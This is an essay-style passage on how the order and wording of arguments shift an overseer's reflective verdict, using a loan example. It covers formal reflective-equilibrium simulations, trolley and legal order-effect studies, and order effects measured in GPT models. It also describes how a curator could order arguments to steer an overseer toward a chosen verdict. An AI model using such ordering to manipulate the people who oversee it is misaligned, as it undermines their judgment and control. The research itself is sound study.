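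In this model, each further pair of opposing arguments, given in the same order, adds half a point to the side that went first, so more balanced evidence makes the verdict more lopsided. After ten matched pairs Hugh is at +5, and he may believe he got there through long and even-handed reflection.

If Hugh already leans towards sending the money by 1 point, he ends at +1.5 whichever of the two arguments he hears first, because his firm prior opinion has the same effect as the first argument had when he was undecided. His verdict is just as lopsided as it was then, but an experimenter who only reversed the order of the arguments would not detect this.

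### What a curator would do with each model

Two arguments for (F) and two against (A) can be arranged in six patterns. The belief-adjustment column uses a starting belief of 0.5 and a strength of 0.5 for every argument.

| Pattern | Belief-adjustment model | Half-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| F F A A | 0.22 | +1 |
| F A F A | 0.34 | +1 |
| F A A F | 0.59 | +1 |
| A F F A | 0.41 | −1 |
| A F A F | 0.66 | −1 |
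| A A F F | 0.78 | −1 |

The side with the last argument always comes out ahead in the belief-adjustment column, while the side with the first argument always does in the half-weight column. A curator who wants Hugh to send the money should therefore put the favourable arguments last under the belief-adjustment model and first under the half-weight model. The order A A F F is the best available to that curator under the belief-adjustment model, but no order is worse for him under the half-weight model.

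The models disagree because they treat Hugh's existing opinion differently. In the belief-adjustment model, the more confident Hugh is, the more an opposing argument lowers his confidence. In the half-weight model, his existing opinion weakens the effect of opposing arguments. Real people may well behave in both ways at different times. The next section gives the measurements.

A curator who wants to be fair has the same difficulty, because giving the weaker side the last word would help it under one model and hurt it under the other. Alternating the sides narrows the range under belief adjustment from 0.22–0.78 to 0.34–0.66 and leaves it unchanged under half weights. A random order favors neither side on average, but Hugh goes through only one order, and every order in the table tilts him toward one side.

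A curator who prefers one side but doesn't know which model applies has an easier task. The order F A A F puts Hugh above 0.5 in one model and at +1 in the other, because the same side goes first and last.

### Forgetting and hardening

Limited memory can also cause a recency effect. Suppose Hugh hears two arguments on each side but remembers only the last three when he decides. He has forgotten the first argument, so he remembers one argument from the side that opened and two from the other. Strictly, this is selection again, since the order has changed which arguments Hugh considers when deciding. It is also the easiest mechanism to remove, because Hugh can work from a written list.

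Other changes in Hugh are harder to undo. In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor imagines a place for moral reflection so well equipped that a person could run simulated copies of themselves. They could learn, for example, what they would have come to value if they had read the moral philosophers Derek Parfit or Peter Singer after the blog LessWrong instead of before. This would properly test for an order effect, since each copy starts fresh. Gloor lists ordering effects among the things that could distort such a reflection, and suggests that a person's attachment to their moral principles might strengthen each time they bring everything they know and endorse into harmony.

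Suppose Hugh believes that family comes first, with an attachment of 1 to that principle. Each time he reconciles a new consideration with the principle, his attachment rises by 1. An objection makes him give up the principle only if its strength is greater than his attachment. An objection of strength 2 would succeed if he heard it at the start, but it would fail if he had first heard two considerations and reconciled them with the principle, because his attachment would then be 3.

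This is a kind of primacy, but it depends on the pauses as well as the order. If a curator asks Hugh to tidy up his views after every argument, his early views have more chances to become fixed, whereas if the curator asks him to wait to do so, his attachment stays at 1 until the objection arrives. But a person who never settled anything wouldn't reach a verdict. Gloor uses "forming convictions" to describe developing opinions that a person starts to safeguard. Gloor thinks that reflection has to become more conservative towards its end, and that no single time for this change is best for everyone.

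### Simulating reflective equilibrium

Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for the harmony that Gloor refers to. To reach it, a person starts with judgments about a subject, looks for principles that account for them, then revises the judgments and principles in turn until they agree. Critics have long complained that this description is too vague to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a procedure that a computer can run.

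Their agent has a fixed pool of sentences and knows from the start which sentences imply which. It holds some of them as commitments and chooses others as a theory. A formula scores each combination on how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how much the theory implies relative to its number of principles, and how faithful the commitments are to the agent's initial ones. In the main examples, these criteria have weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. The agent picks the best theory for its current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The score never falls, so the process always ends.

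The examples use seven sentences and their negations. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. The two can't both be true, but either would make a good principle. In one example, the agent starts out committed to sentences 3 to 7. The scoring favours neither principle, so the program breaks the tie at random. The agent ends either with sentence 2 as its principle, rejecting 4 and dropping 3, or with sentence 1, rejecting 6 and dropping 7. Both results have the highest possible score. Sentence 5 is the only one of the agent's five initial judgments that it keeps in both cases.

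The agent in this model has all the arguments before it starts, yet its best results can still tie. So showing Hugh every argument at once, which removes order in the strict sense, wouldn't guarantee a single verdict. But a small change can break the tie. When Beisbart and colleagues replaced sentence 6 with its negation in the starting commitments, the agent had only one best result, with sentence 1 as its principle. If an overseer's judgments are this evenly balanced, an argument that changes one of them before he starts to systematise could determine his verdict.

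Beisbart and colleagues also ran 500 random sets of starting commitments on the same seven sentences, and 95% of the runs ended at a combination with the highest possible score. When they kept the example starting points and varied the weights, 88% did. A run counts as a success if it reaches any of the top-scoring combinations, so two successful runs can reach opposite conclusions, and these figures don't show how often different routes lead to the same verdict.

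Later tests were less favourable. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) simulated the original model and three variants under a much wider range of conditions. Their chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports that the original model's runs ended at a top-scoring combination about 75% of the time, but reached only about half of the top-scoring combinations that existed. The variants that search only positions near the current one, which is closer to how a person thinks, ended at a top-scoring combination between 33% and 54% of the time, and did so less often as the number of sentences grew. Freivogel and Cacean stress that the results depend heavily on the set-up and draw no general conclusion about how well any version performs.

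Another simulation, in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023), gives the agent cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a principle is a central case plus a tolerance for how far other cases may differ from it. Some cases come with an intuition to accept or reject them. When the intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent can override the intuition, move the central case, change the tolerance or postpone the decision. Once the agent has accepted or rejected a case, that decision is final, and any later change to the principle must be consistent with it.

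Suppose Hugh describes requests for money by four features: whether the borrower is family, whether the need is urgent, whether the borrower has repaid before, and whether Hugh can spare the money. His principle is to lend when a request differs from YYYN in at most one feature. His brother's request is YYNN, one feature away, and Hugh has no firm intuition about it. A friend's request is NYYY, two features away, but Hugh feels strongly that he should lend.

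If Hugh considers his brother first, the principle covers the request and he accepts it. When he comes to the friend, he has to override his intuition, postpone the case or loosen his tolerance, because no central case lies within one step of both his brother's case (YYNN) and the friend's (NYYY). If he considers the friend first, he can move the central case to NYYN or YYYY to fit his intuition. His brother's request is two steps from either, so he turns his brother down. The cases, intuitions and starting principle are the same on both routes, so whether his brother gets the money depends only on the order.

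Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran groups of ten such agents, each reflecting alone. Unless the agents had a lot in common, the ten finished with close to ten different results. Giving them the same starting principle reduced the spread, but they still diverged even when they had the same intuitions and the same order of cases, because they sometimes resolved a conflict in different ways and the differences accumulated. Different orders increased the divergence, and so did a larger number of intuitions, since each one is another chance of a conflict. The agents came close to agreement only when they shared the same starting principle, habits for resolving conflicts, ranking of which features matter most, number of intuitions and order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider this combination very unlikely in real life.

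They also argue that real people would do no better, because the simplifications they make favour success. That is convincing about whether one agent reaches an equilibrium, which the rule against reopening cases ensures, but less convincing about whether several agents reach the same one. An agent that can't revisit its early decisions has path dependence built in. Some of the divergence might disappear if Hugh could reconsider his brother's request after thinking about his friend, depending on how fixed his earlier decision had become.

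### When order ought to matter

Some orders are better than others, whatever the verdict, because one argument can depend on another. The reply that Hugh has refused his brother before makes little sense until he has considered that a request one can't refuse isn't really a request. Similarly, a reader who meets the last step of a proof first has no reason yet to believe it. If Hugh hears such arguments in the wrong order, he hears the words but misses one of the arguments, so the difference in his verdict comes from what he understood.

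These requirements reduce the curator's choice without removing it. If one of the four arguments about the loan has to come before another, 12 of the 24 orders remain. If three have to come in a fixed sequence, 4 remain. A designer should worry about how much the verdict varies among the remaining orders, the ones that Hugh could follow.

People can also agree to let order matter. Baumgaertner and Lassiter point out that courts bind judges to earlier decisions on the same subject, which helps judges who reason separately to agree. The law then depends partly on which case happened to arrive first. People accept this for the sake of consistency, and they needn't believe that the earlier court was more likely to be right.

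A curator who wants a particular verdict could defend the order that favors it by claiming that Hugh can't appreciate the case against the loan until he has understood the case for it. Someone can test this claim without looking at Hugh's verdict by giving him the arguments in the reverse order and asking him to restate each one. If he restates them accurately, he didn't need the curator's order to understand them.

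## Experiments on order and wording

The last speaker has the advantage under the belief-adjustment model, and the first speaker has it under the half-weight model. A curator who wants to influence Hugh, or to avoid influencing him, therefore needs to know how people actually respond. Psychologists and philosophers have run many experiments on this, mostly with short moral and legal cases. Some vary the order of the material and others vary only its wording.

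### What counts as a framing effect

A framing effect occurs when two wordings of the same content, w₁ and w₂, lead to different verdicts, so that

F(a; o, S, π, w₁) ≠ F(a; o, S, π, w₂)

with the same overseer, arguments and order on both sides. In an order effect, the wording stays the same and the sequence changes. Some writers use the term more broadly. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, counts order effects as framing effects, but notes that psychologists and behavioural economists often reserve the term for wording. The narrower sense is more useful here, because a curator can change the order and the wording separately.

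The standard example of a wording effect comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one version, a disease will probably kill 800 people. Program A saves 200 of them for certain, while Program B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. The other version describes the same outcomes in terms of deaths, so that 600 people die under Program A. People tend to choose Program A when the wording counts lives saved and Program B when it counts deaths.

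It is often hard to tell whether two wordings have the same content. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and may read statements about deaths the same way. On that reading, the two wordings describe different prospects, so choosing differently would be reasonable. Hugh's case has a similar problem. "He never paid you back" suggests that the old debt won't be repaid, while "he still owes you for the last one" suggests that his brother might yet pay it.

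Changing who acts in a story is another doubtful case of framing. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich asked whether someone was morally obliged to shoot one person to save others, and described the person with the gun as either "you" or "Jim". Among non-philosophers, 19% said yes for "you" and 53% for "Jim". The effect was reversed among philosophers, with 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a framing effect, because readers know much more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

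### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

The best-known experiments on order use the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it to a sidetrack where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar and reject pushing the hiker, though each action kills one person to save five. Some philosophers justify the difference with the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect.

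The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman wanted to know whether experts are less sensitive to order than other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities, and varied which case came first. Respondents rated each action on a seven-point scale. These are the percentages who gave both actions the same rating:

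| Group | Switch-type case first | Push-type case first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who had just condemned Push tended to rate Switch more harshly than they otherwise would have. Those who had just accepted Switch raised their rating of Push much less, so more of them rated the two cases differently.

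Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found order effects in other kinds of cases. In one pair, someone either snatches a life vest from a drowning person or fails to offer one. Philosophers rated the two as equally bad 38% of the time when the snatching came first and 25% when it came second. In a similar pair about oxygen, the shift was in the opposite direction, from 17% to 29%.

The order of the cases also appeared to influence philosophers' general beliefs, though this result did not hold up in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's next study. After the cases, the researchers asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect. Of the philosophers who had seen the Switch-type case first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had seen the Push-type case first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that some of them judged the cases under the influence of the order and then chose a principle that fitted their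 judgments. This would be a serious problem for reflective approval, since much of reflection consists of looking for principles that account for one's judgments.

### Making people pause

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, the bystander pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. The respondents then answered two problems like the one about the disease, one worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths.

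Half the respondents were in a reflection condition. Before each answer, the instructions asked them to think about arguments on both sides and to consider "different variants of the scenario or different ways of describing the case". The case stayed on the screen, and respondents could not answer for the first 15 seconds but were told to take as long as they liked. Their median time was 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 in the control condition, and 66 seconds on the second, compared with 34.

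This gave the philosophers a good chance of avoiding the order effect. Most of them (77%) said they already knew the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect. Someone who knows the problem, reads Switch and tries to think of variants will probably think of Push, and so have both cases in mind before judging either.

The order effect was still there. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), respondents rated diverting the boxcar in Switch 3.2 on average when it came first (slightly good) and 4.2 when it came second (slightly bad). The difference was 0.62 standard deviations, conventionally a moderate effect. When Switch came first, 24% of respondents gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45% when it came second. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% and 70%.

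Reflection did change people's answers. In the reflection condition, 39% gave the two cases the same rating, compared with 54% in the control condition. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that reflection reduced the difference between the two orders. They also found no smaller order effect among philosophers who knew the problem, claimed expertise in it or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave equal ratings when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The gap was smaller among the other philosophers, at 42% and 52%. The larger gap among ethicists could be due to chance, especially since the researchers compared many subgroups.

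Wording had an even larger effect. On the first disaster problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, and 32% when they were worded in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Instructing people to consider other ways of describing the case didn't measurably help, even though it came close to telling them how to avoid the effect. Answers did move towards an even split on the second problem, which had the opposite wording. People may have noticed the similarity and corrected for it, or they may only have wanted to be consistent with their last answer.

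These results are weaker evidence against reflection than they may seem, because the study could have missed a real reduction in the order effect. Applied to reflection, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's power calculation implies that they would almost certainly have detected a fall in the gap between orders from about 32 percentage points to 12, but would probably have missed a fall of a quarter. The response times also show only that people spent longer on the question, not that they imagined other versions of the case. The study gives good reason to think that a minute and a half of encouraged thought doesn't remove these effects, but little evidence about whether an evening of thought would.

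The effect of order on principles did not replicate. With Switch first, 59% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, and with Push or Drop first, 62% did. However, the choice of cases did influence their view of one principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether harming one person face to face in order to help several is better or worse than doing it less directly. Of the philosophers who had judged Drop, 32% said the face-to-face way was better, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push. A curator might therefore influence Hugh's principles more by selecting cases than by ordering them.

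*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous, 2021), a guest post about a larger study of bias in philosophers, says that later work has confirmed the earlier findings. It still calls the issue of expertise "anything but settled", because researchers had tested only a handful of effects on moral philosophers.

### Which judgments move

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that order changed a judgment only if people normally approved of the action and had just judged one they disapproved of. In one earlier experiment, 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley when they judged it first, and 78% when they judged it after the footbridge case, which is much like Push. Acceptance of the push hardly changed (46% and 48%).

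Wiegmann and colleagues suggested that people transfer a negative judgment to the next case if the two cases seem similar enough. To make each step small, they placed three intermediate cases between Switch and Push and ran the series of five in both directions. When the series began with Switch, 32% of participants said that the agent shouldn't divert the trolley, compared with 68% when it began with Push. For Push, the figures were 76% and 80%. The effect on Switch is very large, but its exact size is uncertain because there were only 25 people in each order. Order can slightly affect judgments of disapproved actions too. In the later and much larger study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the average rating for Push improved from 5.5 to 5.2 when it came second.

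If the pattern held generally, it would help a curator who wanted Hugh to refuse the loan more than one who wanted him to agree. The curator who wanted a refusal could begin with a similar request that Hugh would certainly condemn, perhaps from a cousin who borrowed money and gambled it away. Beginning with a request that Hugh would certainly approve would do little to improve his view of his brother's request.

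Experiments with legal cases suggest that the pattern isn't general. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025), a preprint later published in the peer-reviewed journal *Behavioral Sciences*, reports five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all laypeople. In the first, participants acting as a judge decided whether a patient who wanted to die could lawfully end his life in a hospital so that others could receive his organs. In one version he had multiple sclerosis and in the other he had long-term depression. When the multiple sclerosis case came first, 62% of participants granted the application, compared with 39% when it followed the depression case. Few granted the depression application in either position, 21% when it came first and 9% when it came second. This result fits the pattern that Wiegmann and colleagues described.

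The second study used two versions of a shipwreck case. In one, two starving sailors secretly agree to kill the apprentice and eat him. In the other, all three draw lots and the captain loses. Participants acted as jurors and also rated how reasonable the defence was from 0 to 100. Ratings for the captain's case were fairly stable, at 69 when it came first and 64 when it came second. Ratings for the apprentice's case fell from 52 to 36 when it came after the captain's. Guilty verdicts in the apprentice's case also rose from 71% to 82%, though this change was only borderline significant.

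Jurors judged an action that most of them already condemned more harshly after considering one that most of them excused. This is the opposite of transfer, because the second judgment moved away from the first. It also counts against the idea that people adjust their later answers to look consistent. The experimenters thought the captain's case might have reminded people that the sailors could have drawn lots.

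A third study tested this with 300 participants. One group judged the apprentice's case alone, another judged it after the captain's case, and a third read it with a short statement in which the prosecutor pointed out that the sailors could have drawn lots. The apprentice's case again looked worse after the captain's, but the preprint reports that attempts to produce the same effect by drawing attention to the relevant information failed. Judging a case seems to have had an effect that hearing the corresponding argument did not, and nobody yet knows why. If Hugh also judges examples along the way, a presentation policy that lists only the arguments he hears would therefore miss part of what influences him.

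Most participants seem not to have noticed the influence. In the second study, 61% said the first case had not affected their response to the second. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* also reports that 88% preferred the principle that each case should be decided on its own merits, though 63% gave the same verdict in both cases.

### Learning, memory and instability

Two critiques in the philosophy journal *Synthese* question what the experiments with philosophers show. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood distinguish updating effects from genuine ordering effects. In most of these experiments, people judge the first case before they see the second. If seeing the first case changes how they judge the second, they may have learned something from it, which is not irrational. A genuine ordering effect appears in a judgment people make after they have seen everything.

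Schwitzgebel replied that experts were unlikely to learn anything about such familiar cases in a few minutes. He added that the question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect came after all the cases, so the shift in its endorsement was an ordering effect by the critics' own definition. The first reply is plausible, but the second depends on the shift from 62% to 46% in the 2012 study, which the 2015 study did not reproduce. The objection therefore still has some force. It matters for an AI that answers to reflective approval, because such an AI is concerned with Hugh's final verdict rather than what he would have said along the way.

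Horne and Livengood also argue that perception shows order effects, yet nobody concludes that we should distrust our eyes. They add that order can itself be evidence, since a smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile. Schwitzgebel accepts both points in principle, but thinks the important question is how large and common the effects are. He puts the shifts in his own studies at around 10 to 20 percentage points. Horne and Livengood also suggest that a single questionnaire has no lasting influence on a philosopher. Schwitzgebel answers that the worry is instability, because an opinion that moves one way today and another way next month is a poor foundation for a theory, even if no single influence lasts.

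The philosopher Regina Rini asks why philosophers show order effects at all. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for years already has an answer, and their memory of it shouldn't depend on which case comes first. The explanations she finds most plausible are that some philosophers had never settled on an answer and that others had answers that varied. These are alarming only because philosophers rely on their intuitions in their work. The 2015 study tried to test this by asking respondents whether their opinions had been stable, and those who said yes were just as susceptible to order effects. Rini doubts that the question picked out the right people, because it's embarrassing for a professional to admit to an unstable opinion.

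Both sides would probably agree that an overseer's feeling that he has made up his mind is poor evidence that the order of the arguments didn't affect him. So Arthur can't simply ask Hugh which of Hugh's verdicts to trust.

### How many judgments stay the same

Demaree-Cotton argues that order and wording effects, though real, are too small to make moral intuitions unreliable in general. She treats the difference between two groups as the probability that a different frame would have changed a person's judgment. If 88% of people make a judgment in one order and 66% in the other, there is a 22% chance that the order determined it and a 78% chance that it didn't. Across the order and wording studies she collected, an average of 80% of judgments would have stayed the same.

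The 80% figure leaves out cases in which researchers found no significant effect, so the share that stays the same may be higher for moral judgments as a whole. But the figure may also be too high, because a difference between groups shows only the net movement. If a change of frame moves 30% of people from yes to no and 10% from no to yes, the totals differ by 20 points, although 40% of people changed their minds. Demaree-Cotton's method assumes that nobody moves against the trend, so 80% is the most that could have stayed the same in those experiments.

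She adds that a judgment outside the laboratory may be subject to several frames at once. If each had an independent 20% chance of determining the judgment, it would escape all of them 51% of the time with three frames and 33% with five. She thinks this is possible but notes that nobody has measured how frames combine. It's also unclear whether everyone has a 20% chance of being swayed each time or a fifth of people are swayed every time. The difference matters a great deal for an AI with a single overseer, because in the second case Hugh would be either entirely safe or constantly at risk.

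Demaree-Cotton also expects everyday moral judgments to be steadier than judgments about trolley cases. Research outside ethics has found weaker framing effects where people hold strong attitudes or have a personal stake, and trolley cases involve neither. This is encouraging for Hugh's decision about his brother, but less so for the billions of small decisions that Christiano imagined Arthur making, since Hugh would have no strong attitude towards most of them.

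### The order of evidence in a single case

The experiments above mostly test what Wiegmann and colleagues call between-scenarios effects, which come from changing the order in which people judge different cases. Hugh's position is closer to a within-scenario effect, which comes from changing the order of the information about one case. Most of the evidence on within-scenario effects comes from research on juries and judges, and *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* summarises it as mixed. Most researchers found recency, some found primacy and a few found both.

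An experiment in Poland used six simplified versions of real criminal cases. Each had a part suggesting guilt and a part suggesting innocence, and the experimenters varied which came first. The 120 participants included judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and laypeople, and they gave 715 final ratings of the probability of guilt on a scale from 1 to 10. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, report that ratings were higher when the incriminating part came last. Participants gave these ratings after seeing all the evidence, so Horne and Livengood's objection about learning doesn't apply.

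Some participants also gave a rating halfway through, which made the most recent evidence more influential. This fits the belief-adjustment model's suggestion that asking for estimates less often may reduce recency effects. A curator may therefore change Hugh's verdict by checking his opinion after every argument, even if the arguments and their order are fixed.

### Language models as judges

An AI system might judge in Hugh's place or try to predict what he would say. Bessis and colleagues gave the same six cases, translated into English, to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Each model made 720 judgments under each set of instructions. Each trial ran in a separate session, so nothing carried over between trials, and used a randomly chosen case, order and rating procedure.

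GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating part came last. Once differences between cases and procedures are set aside, order accounts for about 37% of the remaining variation in GPT-4o's ratings and about 9% in GPT-5.2's. The effect in people was closer to GPT-4o's. The smaller effect in GPT-5.2 gives some reason to expect smaller effects in OpenAI's newer models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

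The researchers then tried three changes to the instructions:

- Telling the model to act as an impartial legal expert made no reliable difference to the order effect in either model.
- Telling it to take its time and reason carefully reduced the effect in GPT-4o by about a third of a point on the ten-point scale. It made no reliable difference in GPT-5.2.
- Adding that it should be ready to justify its judgment from the details of the case made no reliable difference in GPT-4o and increased the effect in GPT-5.2 by about 0.4 points.

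The order effect remained under every set of instructions. But the models could answer only with a number. Bessis and colleagues didn't ask for written reasoning because intermediate steps would have interfered with their test of intermediate ratings. Like the 15-second pause, this tests whether encouragement to think helps. It doesn't show what a model would conclude after writing out both sides at length.

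The experiment also measured a kind of sensitivity to wording. The changes to the instructions altered both models' average guilt ratings, although the facts of each case stayed the same. Bessis and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5 showed framing effects much like people's, and other work in which models answered the same problem inconsistently from one run to the next.

Whether an order effect in a model is a fault depends on the model's job. If the model judges in Hugh's place, its verdict shouldn't depend on which half of the file it read first. If it predicts Hugh's judgments, it should reproduce his own order effects. GPT-4o would fail to do this in at least one respect. Giving an intermediate rating amplified the effect of whichever evidence people saw last, but it raised GPT-4o's final guilt rating in both orders. A system trained to predict Hugh could likewise have order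 effects that he doesn't.

### Swapping the positions

Position bias, a related problem, occurs when a judge choosing between several answers favours one because of its place in the list. Bessis and colleagues report that several studies have found it in language models answering multiple-choice questions. They keep it separate from the order of evidence because it concerns the choice of an answer, not how information accumulates.

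The usual test for position bias is to show the judge the same pair of answers twice, with the positions swapped. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs this way. In 70 it picks the same answer both times, in 20 it picks whichever answer came first, and in 10 it picks whichever came second. Position decided the outcome in 30 of the 100 pairs, but the first position won only 110 of the 200 comparisons, or 55%. That average makes the bias look slight because the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

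Counting these reversals needs a control, because a model that answers close questions at random would sometimes reverse itself even if the order stayed the same. The control is to run the same order twice and count the disagreements. Bessis and colleagues checked for a related problem by repeating their baseline test at a setting that makes the model's answers less variable, and the average ratings were almost identical.

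A designer can easily test two answers in both orders. Ten arguments can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so a designer could test only a sample. The sample would still show roughly how often the order changes the verdict, but not which verdict is right.

### Longer reflection

Bailenson's *Claim Strength and Burden of Proof in Interactive Arguments* (1997) is probably the study closest to a two-sided argument. Bailenson gave 48 students nine short disputes on everyday subjects, such as whether baseball has more breaks than other sports. In each dispute, two speakers made three claims each, pretested to make sure the two sides were about equally convincing. Different students saw the same claims with the speakers' order reversed. When asked which speaker had more left to do to prove their point, the students chose the first speaker in 58% of disputes.

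In earlier experiments, the first speaker was at a disadvantage even when he also had the last word, so the effect is neither ordinary primacy nor ordinary recency. Bailenson suggests that the person who starts a dispute sets its terms and the other mainly has to respond. If so, Hugh's verdict may depend on whether the case for the loan begins the discussion or answers an objection, even if both sides get the same time.

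Proposals for reflective approval involve far more deliberation than reading six short claims. The trolley respondents spent about a minute on each case, and the Polish judges and laypeople read two blocks of evidence. None of the participants in these studies were asked to spend hours on a question, hear many arguments on both sides, go back to earlier ones and revise their view before giving a verdict. Longer reflection could weaken the effect of order if it lets people notice and correct for that effect, or it could strengthen the effect, as in the half-weight model.

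An experiment could settle this, but it would have to be large. Suppose the order of the arguments shifts the share of people reaching a given verdict by 20 percentage points after a minute's thought, and researchers want to know whether an evening of reflection halves that shift. They would need four groups, one for each combination of order and length of reflection. Each group would need about 760 people to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The experiment would therefore need around 3,000 participants, half of whom would have to spend an evening on the question.

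## Which verdict counts when the sequence matters

Nobody has run that experiment, so an evening of reflection might remove the effects of order. If it doesn't, better prediction won't fix the proposal that Arthur should do whatever Hugh would approve of on reflection. Arthur could know exactly what Hugh would conclude after every possible evening of thought and still not know what to do, because Hugh's conclusion would depend on the order in which he considered the arguments.

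The argument runs as follows:

- The verdict that Hugh would reach through an acceptable sequence of arguments settles what Arthur should do.
- Different acceptable sequences lead Hugh to different verdicts.
- Nothing independent of those verdicts picks out one acceptable sequence.
- So Hugh's verdict on reflection doesn't settle what Arthur should do.

The word "acceptable" rules out sequences in which someone lies to Hugh, hides something relevant or leaves him too confused to follow. Without this restriction the argument would show little, since anyone can get an odd verdict from a person by deceiving him. The conclusion covers only decisions on which the verdicts differ, so if every acceptable sequence leads Hugh to forbid Arthur to gamble with his savings, that prohibition stands.

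### Three arguments about the loan

Suppose Hugh starts undecided and weighs three arguments. His brother once rescued him (+1), the loan would pay for a course that leads to work (+1), and the last loan is still unpaid (−1.5). He follows the half-weight rule, under which an argument against his current leaning counts for half its strength. Each row below covers two of the six orders, because swapping the two favourable arguments doesn't change the result.

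| Order | Hugh's running total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| for, for, against | +1, +2, +1.25 | send the money |
| for, against, for | +1, +0.25, +1.25 | send the money |
| against, for, for | −1.5, −1, −0.5 | refuse |

Hugh approves in four of the six orders and refuses in the two that begin with the unpaid loan. The arguments are true and he understands them all in every order, so it is hard to call any of the orders unacceptable.

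We could ignore the order and add up the arguments at full strength, which gives +0.5, so Hugh would send the money. But Hugh gives an argument its full strength only when he is undecided or already agrees with it. Once he has heard about the unpaid loan, his brother's rescue counts for half a point. Anyone who says it really counts for a whole point is claiming that Hugh weighs it correctly when he is undecided but not when he is doubtful, and that claim needs a reason.

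### What a verdict can settle

If Hugh's verdict is only evidence, it doesn't settle what Arthur should do. Conflicting verdicts, like conflicting witnesses, make Arthur's decision harder, but it still has a right answer because his brother either will repay or won't. When applied to welfare, this evidential view requires that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them if they are good judges of it, a condition Fumagalli quotes in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*.

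The constitutive view, on which the verdict makes the answer right, has more trouble. If acceptable sequences lead to opposite verdicts and each verdict makes its answer right, then sending the money is both right and wrong for Hugh. A defender could reply that there is sometimes no answer. This is respectable as a theory of value, just as a theory of what makes a pile of sand a heap should be vague because heaps are vague. But Arthur still has to either send the money or keep it.

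An AI designer may not need the verdict to define what is good. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* notes that some philosophers define a person's good as what an ideal version of that person would advise. Coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, aims only at a useful approximation to the good. The commenter allows that some criticisms of the philosophers may also apply to this proposal. Path dependence does apply if the thing to approximate is the end point of reflection, because a designer can't measure the error in an approximation without knowing which end point it should be close to.

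### Whether acceptable sequences disagree

The laboratory evidence only partly supports this premise, because the people whose answers changed with the order had spent a minute or two on cases that meant little to them.

On factual questions, a defender can require the ideal Hugh to update by Bayes' rule, which gives the same result whatever order the arguments come in. This is harder to do for values, because Bayes' rule needs a figure for how much more likely Hugh would be to meet an argument if its conclusion were true than if it were false. But on the constitutive view, the conclusion isn't true or false until Hugh has finished reflecting.

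Carlsmith suggests that even someone with as much information as anyone could want may end up with very different values depending on the order in which he learns facts, reads novels and has experiences, even if he eventually goes through all of them. As support, he points out that in ordinary life people often take their values from whoever they happened to meet. Don Loeb (1995) and Connie Rosati (1995) made the same point about the order of learning when they criticized theories that define a person's good as what he would want if he were fully informed.

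Two people with full information would know the same facts, but Carlsmith argues that this helps less than it seems to on the view he is discussing. If a person can't work out what to want for its own sake from partial knowledge of the world, they can't do it from complete knowledge either. Even if Hugh knew every fact about the loan, he would still have to weigh loyalty against security, and he might weigh them differently depending on how he learned the facts.

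Carlsmith's example is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. A man who thinks of himself as an altruist learns, to his dismay, that it would convert him too. The book contains no falsehoods and no direct errors of logic. Perhaps reading it would brainwash him, or perhaps it would show him a way of life he would rightly find more compelling. After reading it he would take the second view, but that doesn't help him decide beforehand whether ideal reflection would include reading it.

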